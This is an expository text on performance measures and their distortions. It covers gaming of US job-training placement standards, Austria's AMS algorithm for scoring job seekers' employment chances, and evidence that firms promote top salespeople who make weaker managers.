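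The National JTPA Study collected such data in the late 1980s. At the 16 participating agencies, researchers randomly assigned accepted applicants to a group that could enter the programme or a control group that could not for 18 months. Interviewers asked both groups about their work and earnings after about 18 months, and a random subsample again after about 30. Adults gained modestly. The *Review of Recent Pilot, Demonstration, Research, and Evaluation Initiatives* (2003) reports that assignment to the programme raised earnings over 30 months by $1,837 for women and $1,599 for men, but that young people who had left school gained nothing.

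Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2011), in *Do Short-Run Performance Measures Predict Long-Run Impacts?*, used the experiment to test the placement measures. Because nobody is in both the programme and control groups, an experiment can measure the average gain of people who were alike in some way beforehand, but not one person's gain. The researchers therefore formed 43 overlapping groups by characteristics such as education, age, welfare receipt and time since the last job. For each group, they calculated performance on the official measures and estimated the gain by comparing people assigned to the programme with controls, correcting for the roughly four in ten who never enrolled. If the measures were good proxies, the groups with more placements and higher wages would have had the larger gains.

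Comparing each of the four measures with four kinds of gain (earnings and employment, each over 18 and 30 months), separately for men and women, gives 32 comparisons. The table shows how many of them linked a better result on the measure to a *smaller* gain.

| Official measure | Wrong direction, women | Wrong direction, men |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly wage on leaving | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| In work on leaving | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
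| Weekly earnings 13 weeks later | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| In work 13 weeks later | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

For women, for example, each extra dollar in a group's average hourly wage on leaving the programme was associated with an earnings gain $578 *smaller* over 18 months. The strongest relationship was also negative. Groups of women with higher wages on leaving had smaller employment gains, and those wages explained about 12% of the variation in the gains. The measures predicted men's employment gains best, with three of the eight comparisons showing a positive relationship significant at the lenient 10% level.

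It is safer to conclude from these results that the measures had no dependable relationship with the goal than that they were perverse. Heckman and colleagues themselves describe the correlation as essentially zero. Only one of the 32 relationships is significant at the usual 5% level, and one or two would be expected by chance alone. The low explanatory power is also partly due to rough estimates of the gains, since even a perfect proxy could not predict the errors in them. Even so, a system that uses such measures to move money between agencies will largely reward luck.

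Four of the six earlier studies that Heckman and colleagues review reached much the same conclusion, and two had mixed results. The clearest study covered Job Corps, a residential programme for young people. Burghardt and Schochet compared centres that had ranked in the top third on official performance for three years running with centres that had ranked in the bottom third throughout. Trainees' gains, as measured by an experiment, did not differ systematically between the two groups of centres. The study most favourable to performance measures concerned a project that trained welfare recipients as home health aides. They all had similar training for one occupation that was in demand, so early results and later gains had less opportunity to diverge.

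The link is weak partly because good training can lower earnings at first. Someone who finishes a basic course and goes on to college is out of work on the day the programme measures employment, but may earn more for decades afterwards. Jobs in this part of the labour market also began and ended so often that whether a person had one on any single day was partly luck.

The comparison between groups misses some possible effects of the awards. If the awards made every agency work harder and raised everyone's gain by $100, the relationship between measures and gains would be unchanged, and the researchers would have missed the benefit. They could also have missed some harm. In their invented example, group A gains 100 from classroom training and 40 from job search help, while group B gains 30 from the training and 40 from the help. An agency that cares about gains gives A classroom training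 and B job search help, for an average gain of 70. But job search help produces more placements for both groups, so an agency that wants awards gives it to everyone, and the average gain falls to 40. A later comparison would find equal placements and equal gains in the two groups, so it would not reveal the loss.

### Enrolling the people who are easiest to place

*Cream-skimming* means choosing applicants because they will do well on the measure, whether or not they will gain much from the programme. Critics expected it from JTPA before the awards began. Cream-skimming would have reduced the programme's benefits if the people who were easy to place had little to gain, so Heckman and colleagues also examined how gains varied between high and low earners.

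This required assuming that the programme did not change people's rank, so that someone in the middle of the earnings distribution with training would also have been in the middle without it. The gain at each rank is then the difference between the two groups' earnings at that rank. Among women, the lowest fifth gained nothing over 18 months, because they earned nothing with or without the programme. The gain was fairly steady at about $800 from there up to the top tenth, where it was larger. Among men the pattern was also fairly flat, though less certain.

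On these figures, cream-skimming reduced total earnings very little and may have raised them slightly. Once an agency had passed over the lowest fifth of women, its choice among the rest hardly affected the total. But the lowest fifth were surely among those "most in need", and an agency that served only them would have produced no gain in that period. People whom an agency turned away to protect its results would also take little comfort from the small loss of efficiency.

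The comparisons between groups conflict. Women on welfare gained $3,624 over 30 months, while other women lost $947, which suggests that avoiding welfare recipients would have been a mistake. Among men, those who already had a job when they applied gained $2,839 over 18 months, against $719 for the unemployed, which suggests that favouring the more employable applicants would have been right. A few such differences would appear by chance among so many comparisons. Caseworkers were unlikely to find the true pattern themselves, since they rarely learned how former clients were doing years later. Heckman and colleagues cite two studies in which caseworkers could not predict who would gain. Some employment services now use algorithms to predict who will find work, which is a different problem from predicting who will gain.

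Agencies also had only partial control over who took part, because many eligible people had never heard of the programme or didn't apply. Some staff also worked against the incentive. Heckman, Smith and Taber found in 1996 that caseworkers were more likely to accept applicants with poor job prospects, and attributed this to the outlook of social workers.

The Department of Labor tried to counter cream-skimming by adjusting each agency's targets. It started from a level that about three-quarters of agencies had beaten over the previous two years, then raised or lowered it according to local unemployment and the kinds of people the agency enrolled. In 1987, for example, each extra percentage point of welfare recipients among an agency's participants lowered its employment target by 0.276 points. An agency with 35% welfare recipients, against a national average of 29.8%, could therefore earn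 its award with an employment rate 1.4 points lower. By 1993, these adjustments produced employment targets ranging from 37% to 74%.

Courty and colleagues found that agencies enrolled relatively more members of a group when the department gave more credit for that group, even though the formula was so complicated. The 24 characteristics that the department used at one time or another could combine in more than 16 million ways. The researchers compared how each agency's enrolment of different groups changed when the adjustments for those groups changed between 1993 and 1998. The department recalculated the adjustments every two years from national data on past participants, so a single agency had almost no influence on them.

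The additional members also did worse on the placement measure than the members agencies were already choosing. This suggests that agencies had been skimming *within* each group, using information that the formula left out. An agency could get credit for enrolling high-school dropouts and still pick the dropouts who seemed most likely to find a job. The result may also explain why earlier research had found so little cream-skimming. If the adjusted targets had removed part of the reward for it, agencies could have been responding to their incentives without enrolling an unusually employable group.

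### Choosing the day that counts

Agencies could also improve their figures without changing whom they enrolled or how they trained them. Courty and Marschke (2003), in *Making Government Accountable*, trace this problem from JTPA's predecessor, the programme under the Comprehensive Employment and Training Act. Near the end of that programme, the Department of Labor tested the new placement measures without tying money to them. Agencies could choose when to close a case, and an unemployed trainee didn't count as a failure until they did. The department found that some agencies kept people on their books for two or three years after last contact.

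The Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA) required an agency to close a case once the person had received no training services for 90 days. The Department of Labor chose 90 days as a compromise, to give staff time to find someone a job after a course. Because employment was measured on the day the case closed, the rule also let staff choose the measurement date within those 90 days. If a trainee had a job when the course ended, staff could maximise the score by closing the case immediately, since about a quarter of these trainees would no longer have the same job three months later. If the trainee had no job, staff could wait and close the case on the day the trainee found one, or on the ninetieth day if that never happened.

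Agencies did follow this pattern on average. Courty and Marschke published their analysis in 2004 and summarise it in a chapter of *The Performance of Performance Standards* (2011), edited by Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues. Of the trainees they studied, 47.0% had a job on the day training ended and 58.3% had one on the day the agency closed the case, so the delay added 11.3 percentage points to the most important measure. Some trainees may have found those jobs through useful help after the course, so the increase alone doesn't prove that agencies were gaming the measure.

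The agencies' behaviour at the end of the financial year is harder to explain innocently. Suppose an agency has a placement target of 60%, has closed 100 cases, and has 20 more people who have finished training but are still unemployed. It can close their cases today or leave them for next year.

- If 75 of the 100 had jobs, the agency can close all 20 cases, because 75 out of 120 is 62.5%, which still beats the target.
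- If 66 had jobs, it can close only 10, because 66 out of 110 is exactly 60%. It leaves the other 10 for next year.
- If 55 had jobs, it has already missed the target. It may as well close all 20 cases now, so that they don't count against it next year.

In general, an agency just above its target can close *N*ₑ/*S* − *N* unemployed trainees' cases and still meet it, where *N* is the number of cases already closed, *N*ₑ is the number of those with jobs, and *S* is the target. Courty and Marschke found this pattern in the records, where agencies doing either very well or very badly against their target closed unemployed trainees' cases sooner near the end of the year. The trainees' own needs are unlikely to explain this.

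The agencies that moved dates around most also produced smaller earnings gains, which suggests that the practice was not just harmless bookkeeping that the department could have corrected by discounting everyone's figures. Courty and Marschke argue that watching hundreds of cases for the best closing date took staff time away from training. This comparison alone does not prove their explanation, because a badly run agency might both train people poorly and manipulate dates. Evidence from June, the last month of the financial year, strengthens their case. Agencies were more likely to cut training short that month, and people who received training in June gained less.

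Around 1990 the department, concerned that agencies were favouring quick placements over lasting skills, moved the day of measurement to 13 weeks after a case had closed. The change made it harder for agencies to time the measurement for a day when a trainee had a job, and two of the new measures covered the whole 13 weeks. But agencies still knew when the period would end. Early in 1994, Courty and Marschke telephoned the 16 agencies from the experiment to ask what they did during those weeks. Nine of the eleven that answered described keeping in touch with former trainees or their employers, or offering them extra help, but contact stopped after the thirteenth week. One agency called trainees in weeks 2, 6, 10 and 13 and arranged counselling for anyone who was out of work. Others paid for childcare, transport or clothing, or urged employers to be patient.

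Much of this help was probably useful, since keeping a job for three months is better than losing it after one. The sudden end of the help shows that the measure influenced how long agencies offered it. Courty and Marschke suggest measuring employment on a random date within a long period, much as tax authorities choose returns to audit at random. Agencies that couldn't predict the date would have to help people stay in work throughout the period.

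### Does a measure get worse once it earns money?

Under Goodhart's law, a measure should correlate less closely with the goal once people are rewarded for scoring well on it. *A General Test of Gaming* (Courty and Marschke, 2004) turns this prediction into a test. A researcher estimates the correlation between the measure and the true goal before and after the reward is introduced, and concludes that people are gaming the measure if the correlation has fallen.

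Suppose, for illustration, that each agency's placement score is the sum of its true effect on trainees and luck, which are independent and each have variance 1. The correlation between score and effect is then 1/√2, or 0.71, as for the appraisal scores in the promotion example. Once there is an award, agencies also start choosing their closing dates, some much more than others. If this adds a third independent component with variance 1, the correlation falls to 1/√3, or 0.58. If each point an agency adds this way also takes half a point from its true effect, because staff are watching dates instead of teaching, the correlation falls to 0.45.

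Courty and Marschke used the introduction of the 13-week measures to try the test on JTPA. In *A General Test for Distortions in Performance Measures* (2008), they reported some evidence that the correlation fell. The evidence is fairly weak, and a positive result would not by itself show what the agencies were doing. The test also misses any gaming that every agency does equally, because such gaming leaves the correlation unchanged, as coaching the whole staff did in the promotion example.

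Records from before a measure is rewarded can't show how easy it will be to manipulate, so the usual advice to choose a measure that has correlated strongly with the goal in the past doesn't address this risk. Courty and Marschke conclude that the only way to find out how easily a measure can be manipulated is to put it into use and watch what people do.

### Revising the measures

The Department of Labor monitored the programme and repeatedly revised its performance measures. Courty and Marschke describe a cycle of trial and error in which officials introduce a measure, local managers learn to game it, and officials eventually notice and change it. Local managers have the advantage because they work with the programme every day. Courty and Marschke note that lobbying and changes in political priorities could also explain some revisions, although they found no evidence of this for the ones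 they studied most closely.

Dropping the department's early measure of cost per person employed was a sensible revision, but it lowered trainees' average earnings gains. The measure was meant to encourage efficiency, but officials came to believe that it discouraged longer and more expensive courses, and they phased it out around 1990. (Companies that sold classroom training had also lobbied for this.) Agencies then offered more classroom training in vocational skills, which Marschke found produced the smallest earnings gains of any kind of training. The cost measure had unintentionally discouraged agencies from offering these courses. The fall in average gains offset the benefit of moving the measurement date, which had encouraged agencies to offer training with more lasting effects.

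Measuring employment 13 weeks after trainees left did not give officials a better way to tell which agencies were succeeding. In comparisons by Heckman and colleagues, the 13-week measures usually predicted gains even less well than the measures taken on leaving. The later measures could still have improved the programme by discouraging quick fixes.

In 2000 the programme under the Workforce Investment Act replaced JTPA. It extended the follow-up period to six months, surveyed trainees and employers about their satisfaction, and compared participants' earnings before and after the programme. This comparison seems much closer to measuring a gain than placement is, but it can overstate the gain because people often apply for training just after losing a job, when their earnings are unusually low and would recover anyway. Economists call this temporary fall in earnings the *Ashenfelter dip*.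 Rosa was earning nothing when she enrolled and $1,000 a month afterwards, so the full $1,000 would be counted as a gain from the programme, although the programme made no difference to her earnings.

The new programme also dropped the formula that had adjusted each agency's targets according to the people it enrolled, and officials negotiated the targets instead. This revived the old concern about cream-skimming. In 2002 the General Accounting Office, which investigates federal spending for Congress, concluded that in some places the need to meet targets might be the main factor in deciding who received services. By 2008, Courty and colleagues report, some analysts were asking for the formula back.

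The Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act of 2014 replaced the 2000 system and restored the use of a formula in setting targets. Its main placement measures are the proportions of participants in work in the second and fourth quarters after they leave, and their median earnings in the second quarter. States also report on qualifications, progress in training, and service to employers. Each state negotiates its targets with the federal government, starting from a statistical model that accounts for the local economy and participants' characteristics. After the year ends, officials rerun the model with the actual conditions and participants and adjust the targets to reflect the results. States then negotiate targets with their local areas.

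Several of the old gaps are now narrower. An agency still can't count someone as having left until 90 days have passed without a service, but the official leaving date is then the day of the last service. Staff therefore can't simply wait for the person to find a job, though they can still delay the date by providing another service. Employment figures come mainly from the wage records that employers file for unemployment insurance, which are harder to influence than answers to a telephone survey. But the measures are still levels, so Rosa and Frank each count as one person in work. Only the model accounts for the difference between them, and it should set a higher target for a state that enrols many people like Rosa.

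## Scoring job seekers by their predicted chance of work

American agencies counted placements after training, but the Austrian employment service, the Arbeitsmarktservice (AMS), planned to forecast people's chances of employment beforehand and use the forecast to help decide who got training. Bachberger-Strolz, in *Profiling, Targeting, Algorithmen, künstliche Intelligenz*, dates the idea to about 2015, when unemployment was rising faster than the budget for dealing with it. AMS commissioned a model from the Vienna research company Synthesis Forschung and intended to require its advisers to use it from January 2021. The model, officially named AMAS, became known as the AMS algorithm.

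AMS wanted to use its limited money to get as many people as possible into work, so it needed to know whom support would help. The model instead predicted who would find work. This mismatch is a problem of *construct validity*, the degree to which a measure captures what it is meant to capture, and it would arise even if nobody tried to manipulate the score.

### How the score works

*Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell* (Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter, 2018) describes the model, which uses a person's sex, age, citizenship, education, health impairments, care duties, type of occupation, employment history over the past four years and local job market. AMS would repeat the calculation while the person remained unemployed.

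The model's training label has a short-term version, at least 90 days of unsubsidised work in the next seven months, and a long-term version, at least 180 days in the next two years. The table shows how AMS would have sorted people using the two predictions. It also lists the support AMS planned for each group, according to *Statistical Profiling as a Targeting Tool* (Eppel, Huemer and colleagues, 2025).

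| Group | Predicted chance | Planned support |
|---|---|---|
| High | Over 66% for the short-term outcome | Little, with no wage subsidies and few kinds of training |
| Medium | Everyone else | Intensive counselling and access to every programme |
| Low | Under 25% for the long-term outcome | Mainly cheaper outside counselling, which put personal stability before a quick job |

Some fixed rules overrode the score. Anyone with a job offer went into the high group, and nobody under 25 could go into the low one. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, people in the low group would have kept access to 90–95% of support measures, but not to expensive specialised training.

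The model adds up points for each characteristic and converts the total, *s*, into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). In the published short-term equation, a young Austrian man with only compulsory schooling, steady service work, no recent unemployment and a good local job market scores 0.10 points, which gives him a 52% chance of work. An apprenticeship adds 0.28 points and raises his chance to 59%, while a health impairment subtracts 0.67. Employment history can matter most, and spells of unemployment in at least three of the past four years *add* 1.98 points, probably because people with this history tend to be seasonal workers who return to the same trade every year.

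### How accurate was it?

Holl and colleagues checked the model on about 440,000 cases with complete records. At the start of unemployment, 32% fell into the high group and 4% into the low group. The forecast was right for 80% of the high group and 85% of the low group.

The thresholds account for much of this accuracy. If the predicted chances are correct, at least 66% of the high group must succeed and at least 75% of the low group must fail. Holl and colleagues give no accuracy figure for the medium group, which contained nearly two-thirds of the cases and the hardest to predict. An accuracy of 85% means that about 2,600 of the roughly 17,600 cases in the low group ended in at least six months' work within two years. The low group made up a much larger share of people who stayed unemployed, at 45% after one year and 65% after two.

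Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), noted that the model did not include motivation, addiction, debts or housing. Advisers could ask about these things, so they could add information that the score lacked. Eppel and colleagues cite a study by van den Berg and colleagues that compared forecasts by job seekers, caseworkers and machine learning. No single source was consistently best, and combining all three looked most promising.

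### Sex, age and care duties

Critics soon objected that the model appeared to treat people unequally by gender and citizenship (Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues, 2025, *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*). The model subtracted 0.14 points for being a woman, 0.15 for having care duties and 0.70 for being 50 or older. A young woman who otherwise matched the man in the example had a predicted chance of 49%, or 45% if she also had care duties. For an otherwise identical woman over 50 with care duties, it was 29%.

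The model counted care duties only for women, as Holl and colleagues note in their list of variables. Their results table confirms this, since it has 81,000 combinations of characteristics and would need 108,000 if men could have care duties too.

AMS planned to give the most help to the medium group, so a lower score could mean more help. If the young man had been unemployed in one of the past four years, his chance would be 68%, which would put him in the high group. A woman with the same record would have a 65% chance, which would put her in the medium group, with more support. Among the cases with complete records, about 74% of women and 58% of men started in the medium group. But a woman near the lower threshold could lose access to a course because of the same deduction.

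AMS answered that it had already used these characteristics to define the target groups of its programmes. It also presented the score as a description of people's chances, which advisers could correct. This is a reasonable defence of the forecast, because a model that left out sex could overestimate women's chances in a labour market that treats them worse. But the defence doesn't justify using the forecast to ration training, since a woman whom employers have treated unfairly may gain as much from a course as anyone else. *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (Allhutter, Cech and colleagues, 2020) connects the system to austerity politics, and a smaller budget makes the rationing rule matter more.

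### A good chance and a large gain

Suppose AMS has one training place and three applicants. Martin is a roofer who would find work sooner with a crane licence. Petra is a sales assistant who already knows most of what the course teaches. Yusuf trained as an electrician abroad and needs an Austrian certificate. The figures are invented and, for simplicity, use one chance of work instead of the model's two.

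| Job seeker | Chance without training | Chance with training | Gain, in percentage points | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Martin | 80% | 86% | 6 | High |
| Petra | 50% | 52% | 2 | Medium |
| Yusuf | 20% | 32% | 12 | Low |

AMS's plan would favour Petra, who gains least. Giving the place to Yusuf would add six times as much employment as giving it to Petra. But always helping the person with the lowest chance of work would also be a mistake. If Yusuf's main obstacle were heavy debts, his score would still be 20%, because the model doesn't record debts, but the course might add only one point, and Martin should then get the place.

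The equation subtracts 0.21 points from the score of anyone who had taken a training course in the previous four years. This doesn't mean that the courses hurt them, since advisers may have sent people who were already struggling. The figure is therefore useful for forecasting employment but not for deciding whether to offer someone a course.

AMS chose this plan because it thought that people in the high group would mostly find work anyway, and that those in the low group were too far from employment to gain much from expensive programmes. It also told clients that outside counselling for the low group would free advisers' time for the medium group. These claims about gains can be tested.

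### Did the medium group gain more?

Eppel and colleagues, economists at the Austrian Institute of Economic Research, tested them on people unemployed between 2014 and 2017, before the score could influence who got help. They had no access to AMS's own calculations, so they rebuilt the model and chose thresholds of 55% and 30% to give groups of about the right size. They compared people who entered each programme with similar people who didn't enter one that month. The table shows the estimated gain in the share of people in unsubsidised work three years later.

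| Programme | Gain in medium group, percentage points | Gain in low group, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Training commissioned by AMS | 4.5 | 2.3 |
| Subsidies for courses on the open market | 5.7 | 6.5 |
| Temporary jobs in public and non-profit organisations | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| Wage subsidies, if they created every subsidised job | 18.3 | 23.9 |
| Wage subsidies, if they created none of the jobs | 1.0 | 0.0 |

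Eppel and colleagues conclude that moving resources to the medium group would not bring the efficiency AMS hoped for. The table supports this conclusion for the plan as a whole, but AMS was probably right about the training it commissioned, which was the largest of the four programmes. Moving 100 of these training places from the low group to the medium group would put about two more people in work three years later. Eppel and colleagues qualify this result by noting that the relative gain was slightly larger in the low group, because fewer people there would have worked anyway, but the absolute gain matters more for a service with a fixed number of places.

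Given the standard errors, the differences for open-market courses and temporary jobs could be due to chance. Wage subsidies clearly help the low group more if none of the subsidised jobs would have existed otherwise. An earlier study estimated that about half would have existed anyway, and at that rate the low group still gains more. A later version of the paper, *Algorithmic Profiling*, concludes more cautiously that there is "no systematic evidence" that programmes work less well for people with low prospects.

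These estimates describe people whom caseworkers had chosen for the programmes. The low-group clients who got training may have been unusually promising, in which case others in the group would gain less. The figures also leave out costs, which were part of AMS's argument. But the effects varied a lot even within each group, so three groups were too coarse for choosing who should get a place. Eppel and colleagues cite similar evidence from Kentucky, where Black and colleagues (2003) found little systematic relationship between how long people were predicted to claim benefits and how much compulsory employment services helped them.

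### Assigning places by estimated gain

A service could instead estimate how much each programme would help each person. One method is a *causal forest*, a large collection of decision trees. Each tree looks for groups that differ in how much better participants do than similar non-participants, whereas an ordinary forecasting tree looks for groups with different chances of work. Averaging the trees gives an estimate of each person's gain from each programme. Researchers can then build a *policy tree*, a short series of yes-or-no questions that assigns people to programmes to maximise the total estimated gain.

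Mascolo, Bearth and colleagues (2024), in *From Average Effects to Targeted Assignment*, applied this method to Swiss records. Their main sample contained 113,329 citizens and permanent residents who became unemployed in 2014 and early 2015. Three years later, people who had received a temporary wage subsidy were doing slightly better than they would have without it. The subsidy tops up the pay of those who take a temporary job for less than their benefits. Basic courses, such as training in how to apply for jobs, had reduced people's employment and earnings. The other two kinds of programme, which included language and computer courses, had no significant effect.

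Mascolo and colleagues found that reassigning people by estimated gain did no better than the caseworkers' choices when the number of places in each programme stayed the same. Allowing more people to receive the wage subsidy raised average employment in the third year by up to half a month. The number of places in a good programme seems to have mattered more than who got them. The possible gain also depends on finding enough temporary jobs and preventing subsidised firms from undercutting others.

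Other studies found more room to improve how people are assigned to programmes. Lechner and Smith studied Swiss programmes in 1998 in *What is the Value Added by Caseworkers?*. According to Eppel and colleagues, they found that caseworkers did about as well as random assignment, while rules based on estimated effects did significantly better. Mascolo and colleagues report that in Belgium, Cockx and colleagues (2023) found that simple policy trees assigned people better than either caseworkers or chance. Recent immigrants to Belgium who spoke the local language poorly gained more from training than others did, though a forecast of employment might well have ranked them low. In *Active labour market policies for the long-term unemployed*, Goller, Harrer and colleagues (2021) found "substantial improvements" from simple rules in a sample of 10,000 long-term unemployed people in Germany.

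These gains are simulated, and they depend on the records containing everything that affected both which programme a person joined and their later employment. If caseworkers sent more motivated people to one programme, its estimated effect may include the effect of motivation. Despite a correction, the Swiss comparison group may still include too many people who were about to find work, which would make the programmes look less effective than they are.

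Choosing the programme with the highest estimated gain also favours estimates that happen to be too high, just as promoting the top scorer favours people who were lucky. Suppose four programmes would help someone equally, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The highest estimate will be about 2 points too high on average. Researchers can detect this overestimate by testing the rule for assigning programmes on people whose records they didn't use to create it.

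An employment service can much more easily build and defend a forecast of whether someone will find work than an estimate of how much its help will improve that person's prospects. It can check the forecast by waiting to see whether the person finds work, but it can check the effect of its help only by comparing groups, as the JTPA experiment did.

### Would advisers follow the score?

AMS always described the score as advice. In its training slides (AMS, 2020), it called the score a "second opinion" and left the decision to advisers, except where a fixed rule applied or the result of a further check, the *Perspektivencheck*, differed from their judgment. But in August 2020 Austria's data protection authority banned AMS from using the system from January 2021 unless the law gave it suitable authority. The authority also argued that some advisers might rely entirely on the score, which mattered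 because EU data protection law restricts decisions that significantly affect people if a computer makes them alone.

The Federal Administrative Court overturned the ban in December 2020, but the Supreme Administrative Court annulled that ruling three years later. The lower court then had to decide whether the score would largely determine advisers' decisions, and on 1 September 2025 it ruled for AMS. PPC Land reports that the court relied on several safeguards: advisers had to interview people before assessing them, could correct the score, and were monitored to catch routine acceptance of it. The data protection authority could still bring an extraordinary appeal, according to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025).

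By the time AMS won in court, it had already deleted the system's data and development work, in autumn 2020, losing almost all of an investment of about €2.5 million, as VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports. AMS head Johannes Kopf said the service had acted lawfully and that public prejudgement had damaged trust in institutions. He also said AMS would not revive the system, and that anyone building one now would probably use AI instead of regression.

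A Swiss field experiment suggests that advisers might have ignored the score. Behncke, Frölich and Lechner (2009), in *Targeting Labour Market Programmes*, gave a randomly chosen half of the caseworkers in several employment offices a system that estimated how much each programme would benefit a client, which is the right thing to estimate. All the caseworkers remained free to choose programmes. The sample included 35,390 job seekers. Caseworkers with the system largely ignored it, and J-PAL's *Targeting Labor Market Programs to Jobseekers Who Need Them Most in Switzerland* reports no effect on their choice of programme. Eppel and colleagues describe a similar result from Amsterdam, where caseworkers who learned which programmes worked did not use those programmes more.

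Austrian advisers might have behaved differently, since their system was to be compulsory and a client's group affected which funds were available. Behncke and colleagues concluded that caseworkers would follow such advice only if given strong incentives or compelled to. AMS could have applied that kind of pressure, but this would have weakened its argument in court that advisers made the decisions.

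## Promoting the best salesperson to manager

Employers can promote people based on the wrong measure, much as AMS predicted who would find work when it needed to know whom a course would help. A sales record shows how well someone sells, but a firm choosing a sales manager needs to know how well that person would run a team.

Laurence Peter and Raymond Hull made the problem famous in 1969 with a satirical book, *The Peter Principle*, which claims that "every employee tends to rise to his level of incompetence" because firms keep promoting people who do their jobs well until they reach a job they do badly, where they stay. Economists mostly use the name for a narrower claim, that firms promote the people who are best at their current job over those who would make the best managers.

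### Luck or the wrong skills

Newly promoted people often do worse than their record suggested, and luck alone could explain it. Lazear (2003), in *The Peter Principle*, imagines a firm that promotes everyone who tosses three heads in a row. One employee in eight succeeds. When those promoted try again, seven in eight fail, though their ability hasn't changed. This regression to the mean is milder for sales records, which reflect ability as well as luck, but it occurs under any promotion rule.

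A firm that understands this sets a higher bar. In Lazear's example, someone of ability *a* produces 1 + *a*/2 in the easy job and *a* in the difficult one, so the difficult job suits anyone whose ability is above 2. The firm sees only a score, half of which is luck on average, as in the earlier promotion example, so it should promote only people who score above about 4. Someone who just clears this bar will probably score about 2 the next time. The promotion was still correct, even though the drop looks like a collapse. If luck varied only a tenth as much, a bar just above 2 would be enough.

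The other common explanation is that the new job needs different skills. Lazear's model can include this by dividing ability into a general part, which helps in both jobs, and a part specific to each job. A salesperson who is very good at closing deals brings general ability to the manager's job but has little use for that particular skill there. Lazear also considers that people may work hard to win a promotion and relax once it is decided. The table shows what each explanation predicts for the people who were promoted and for those who missed out.

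| Explanation | People who won promotion | People who missed out |
|---|---|---|
| Luck in the earlier results | Do worse | Do better, because their bad luck ends |
| Skills specific to the old job | Do worse | Stay the same |
| Effort to win the contest | Do worse | Do worse |

The last column is hard to use in practice because people who miss a promotion may also become discouraged and sell less, which would hide any recovery from bad luck. The table also compares people only with their own past performance, so it can't show whether the firm should have promoted somebody else.

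To tell whether a firm is promoting the wrong people, researchers have to compare managers with one another. If luck alone explains why top sellers disappoint as managers, they still make the best managers on average, though not as good as their sales suggested. If they make worse managers than weaker sellers do, the firm could improve its management by promoting different people.

Lazear thought that firms mostly promote the right people, and pointed out that they rarely demote anyone. This is weak evidence, because a firm never sees how the runner-up would have performed as manager. It could choose badly for years without finding a reason to demote anyone.

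### What happened at 131 firms

*Promotions and the Peter Principle* (Benson, Li and Shue, 2019) compares managers using records from a company whose software calculates salespeople's pay. The records cover 38,843 sales workers at 131 American firms between 2005 and 2011, of whom 1,553 became managers. Most of the workers sold expensive products or services to other businesses. The study compares each person's sales over the previous year with those of colleagues in the same firm at the same time, so that a boom is not mistaken for talent.

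Higher sales improved a worker's chance of promotion. The average worker had a 0.23% chance of promotion in any month. Selling twice as much added 0.074 percentage points, about a third of that average. Being the top seller in a team added 0.66 points, even controlling for the person's own sales.

Judging the new managers was harder, because a manager who inherits a good team will have good sales figures. Benson and colleagues therefore followed salespeople who worked under more than one manager. If someone sold more under one manager than under the others, after allowing for how the whole firm was doing, the researchers attributed the difference to that manager. A manager's *value added* is the average of these changes across everyone who moved to or from the manager's team.

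Better sellers tended to be worse managers. When one new manager had sold twice as much as another before promotion, the first manager's subordinates each sold about 6% less. In a typical team of five, the loss equals almost a third of one salesperson's sales. The estimate is significant only at the 10% level, and earlier sales explain less than 2% of the differences between managers. The estimate is slightly stronger for managers who moved to a different team, which makes it unlikely that the decline came just from lucky teams returning to normal after a member was promoted.

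The result could still mislead, because nobody knows how well the people who stayed in sales would have done as managers. Suppose a firm rates each salesperson's potential as a manager out of 10 and promotes everyone who scores at least 8. If most of the promoted stars score 8 and most of the promoted ordinary sellers score 10, the stars will be worse managers on average, even though the firm held both groups to the same standard. But if the firm promotes stars who score only 5, the lowest-rated star promoted will be a 5 and the lowest-rated ordinary seller an 8. To find out whether firms lower the standard for stars, researchers therefore need to compare the people in each group who only just qualified for promotion. The economist Gary Becker proposed this kind of test for detecting discrimination.

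Benson and colleagues identified these people from changes in how many workers a firm promoted each month. Some people promoted in a month with many promotions would have missed out in a month with fewer. For each worker, the researchers measured the month's promotion rate among everyone at the firm outside that worker's team, so that one outstanding candidate couldn't affect it.

Among people who barely won promotion, average value added was 0.62 for those from the bottom third of sellers, −0.02 for the middle third and −0.50 for the top third. The scale is logarithmic, so compared with an average manager, the first group raised their subordinates' sales by about 85% and the last group lowered them by about 40%. The individual estimates are too noisy to take such large effects literally, but chance is unlikely to explain the differences between the groups (p = 0.004). Firms seem to have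 accepted less managerial promise from people who sold a lot.

The researchers found no sign that star sellers made up for this as managers by bringing in more sales themselves, expanding their teams faster or being better at keeping good staff. Firms gave them slightly larger teams, which put more people under the weaker managers.

### A better predictor, and the cost of ignoring it

Salespeople who work on an order together share the credit, so Benson and colleagues could also use the records to count how many coworkers each person usually worked with. At a given level of sales, people who shared credit with more coworkers were less likely to be promoted, but seemed to make better managers when they were. "Lone wolves", who never shared an order, were more likely to be promoted and seemed to make worse managers.

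The evidence about collaboration is weaker than the evidence about sales. The link between collaboration and good management is significant only at the 10% level, and is not significant among people who only just won promotion. Collaboration might also reflect something else, such as experience with complicated products.

A firm that started promoting people for collaboration could also ruin its measure of collaboration. Salespeople could add one another's names to orders without working together, which would raise the number of shared orders without teaching anyone to run a team. Sales are harder to fake, and the firm wants them anyway.

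Benson and colleagues estimated the cost of promoting top sellers by predicting how well each salesperson would manage, based on sales, collaboration and length of service. They then compared the people who were promoted with their teammates. The average teammate who was not promoted would have raised subordinates' sales by about 12% more, so the firms did slightly worse than if they had chosen at random. The teammate with the highest prediction would have raised subordinates' sales by about 30% more.

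The 30% estimate could be too low, because a firm knows things about its staff that the software doesn't record and could use that knowledge to choose even better managers. It could also be too high, because the highest prediction is often an overestimate.

### Why firms might accept worse managers

Firms may know this and still promote top sellers, because doing so gives salespeople who hope to be promoted a reason to sell more. Managers in these firms earned roughly twice the base salary of the people they managed, and had more prestige and security.

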